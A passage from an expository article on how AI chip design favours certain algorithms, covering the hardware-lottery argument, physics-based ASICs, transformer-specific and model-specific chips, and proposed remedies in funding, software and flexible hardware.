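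Chip makers need an established method to design for, though. According to Hooker, a chip pays off only if people will use it for the same purpose for more than three years. A new method therefore has to be tested on chips designed for other methods. If it needs a third as many operations as the standard method but reaches only a tenth of the utilisation, it takes 3.3 times as long, and most researchers would drop it. On a chip where it reached the same utilisation as the standard method, it would be three times as fast. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build even more specialised chips for them.

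Researchers can often escape this loop by rewriting an idea as a series of matrix multiplications. Sometimes this loses nothing, as when Chellapilla's team unrolled convolutions in 2006, but in other cases it changes the idea. Researchers had to remove the non-linear step between tokens from recurrent networks, and language models pruned in Nvidia's regular pattern without retraining lost much of their quality. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also point out that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be reduced to matrix multiplication.

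### Physics-based chips

In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) argue for chips whose design starts from the physics of the circuit. Several of them work at Normal Computing, which develops this technology, so they have an interest in its success.

Ordinary digital circuits use energy and transistors to enforce ideal behavior. Their arithmetic circuits have no memory of earlier inputs, signals travel in one direction, the same input always gives the same output, and a clock synchronizes the parts. A physics-based chip gives up some of these properties. For example, it might use a circuit's natural noise to draw random samples, which image generators need in large numbers. Multiplying two numbers takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital circuit, but may take only a handful of components in a physics-based one.

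Aifer and colleagues say the most popular algorithms in machine learning consist mainly of matrix multiplication because a large community of researchers has, in effect, spent years fitting algorithms to GPUs. They want physics-based chips to get similar help, and propose judging each chip by the best version of an algorithm that anyone can fit to it. This standard would be fair to a new chip, but it would make failure hard to establish, because supporters could always say that the best version hasn't been found.

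A chip that speeds up only part of an algorithm also has a limited effect. If that part takes up a share x of the running time, then

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

A chip that made 80 per cent of a program's work instantaneous would speed up the whole program only fivefold. To get a larger speedup, researchers would have to redesign algorithms so that the chip can accelerate more of the work.

The evidence so far comes from small prototypes. One solved an optimisation problem with 1,440 variables more than 1,000 times as fast as programs on CPUs, which are a weaker baseline than GPUs. Such prototypes often lose their advantage on larger problems because moving data on and off the chip takes too long.

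### Chips for one architecture or one model

Other companies are building chips specifically for the method that already dominates. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Taalas, another start-up, went further in 2026 with a chip that has the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. Fetching weights from memory normally limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. Taalas's chip avoids that step, but a new model needs a new chip.

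Yazdanbakhsh worries that chips designed around transformers could crowd out alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Text diffusion is a weak example of this risk for GPUs, since most text diffusion models are built from transformer layers. The risk is greater with chips like those from Taalas, which can't run a different model. But as long as companies also keep buying GPUs, researchers can still test alternatives on them, and the specialized chips only add a cheap way to run the dominant model.

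### Remedies

Hooker mainly proposes making it cheaper to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithm. She wants steady public and private funding for hardware without an immediate market, such as optical, analogue and brain-inspired chips. She mentions a $1.5 billion programme from DARPA and a $47 billion Chinese fund for semiconductors, but warns that even this may be too little, because chips made from new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop. Reconfigurable chips such as FPGAs would avoid committing to one use, but they are hard to program.

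For software, Hooker recommends specialised programming languages that work across chips, automatic tuning, and tools that show researchers how an algorithm performs on different hardware. These remedies have advanced the most. Language models can now write a competitive kernel in about an hour, so a lack of fast code is less of a reason to abandon an idea. But a kernel can't add circuits that a chip lacks. Hooker also warns that automation leaves researchers knowing even less about the machines that shape their results.

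Yazdanbakhsh would accept somewhat less efficient chips in return for flexibility. For example, a chip could combine fixed circuits for common operations with a programmable part for new ones. He also wants to cut the chip design cycle from years to months, and wants every proposal for a new model to describe the hardware the model needs. He and Wassenberg cite Nvidia as a precedent because it made its graphics chips programmable before AlexNet needed them.

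Chen and colleagues give universities a larger role because they think the industry's focus on large language models can hold back the search for new directions. But universities can rarely afford large training runs. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. If the advantage of a future rival to the transformer also appears mainly at large scale, small academic experiments could miss that advantage even on a chip that suits the rival.
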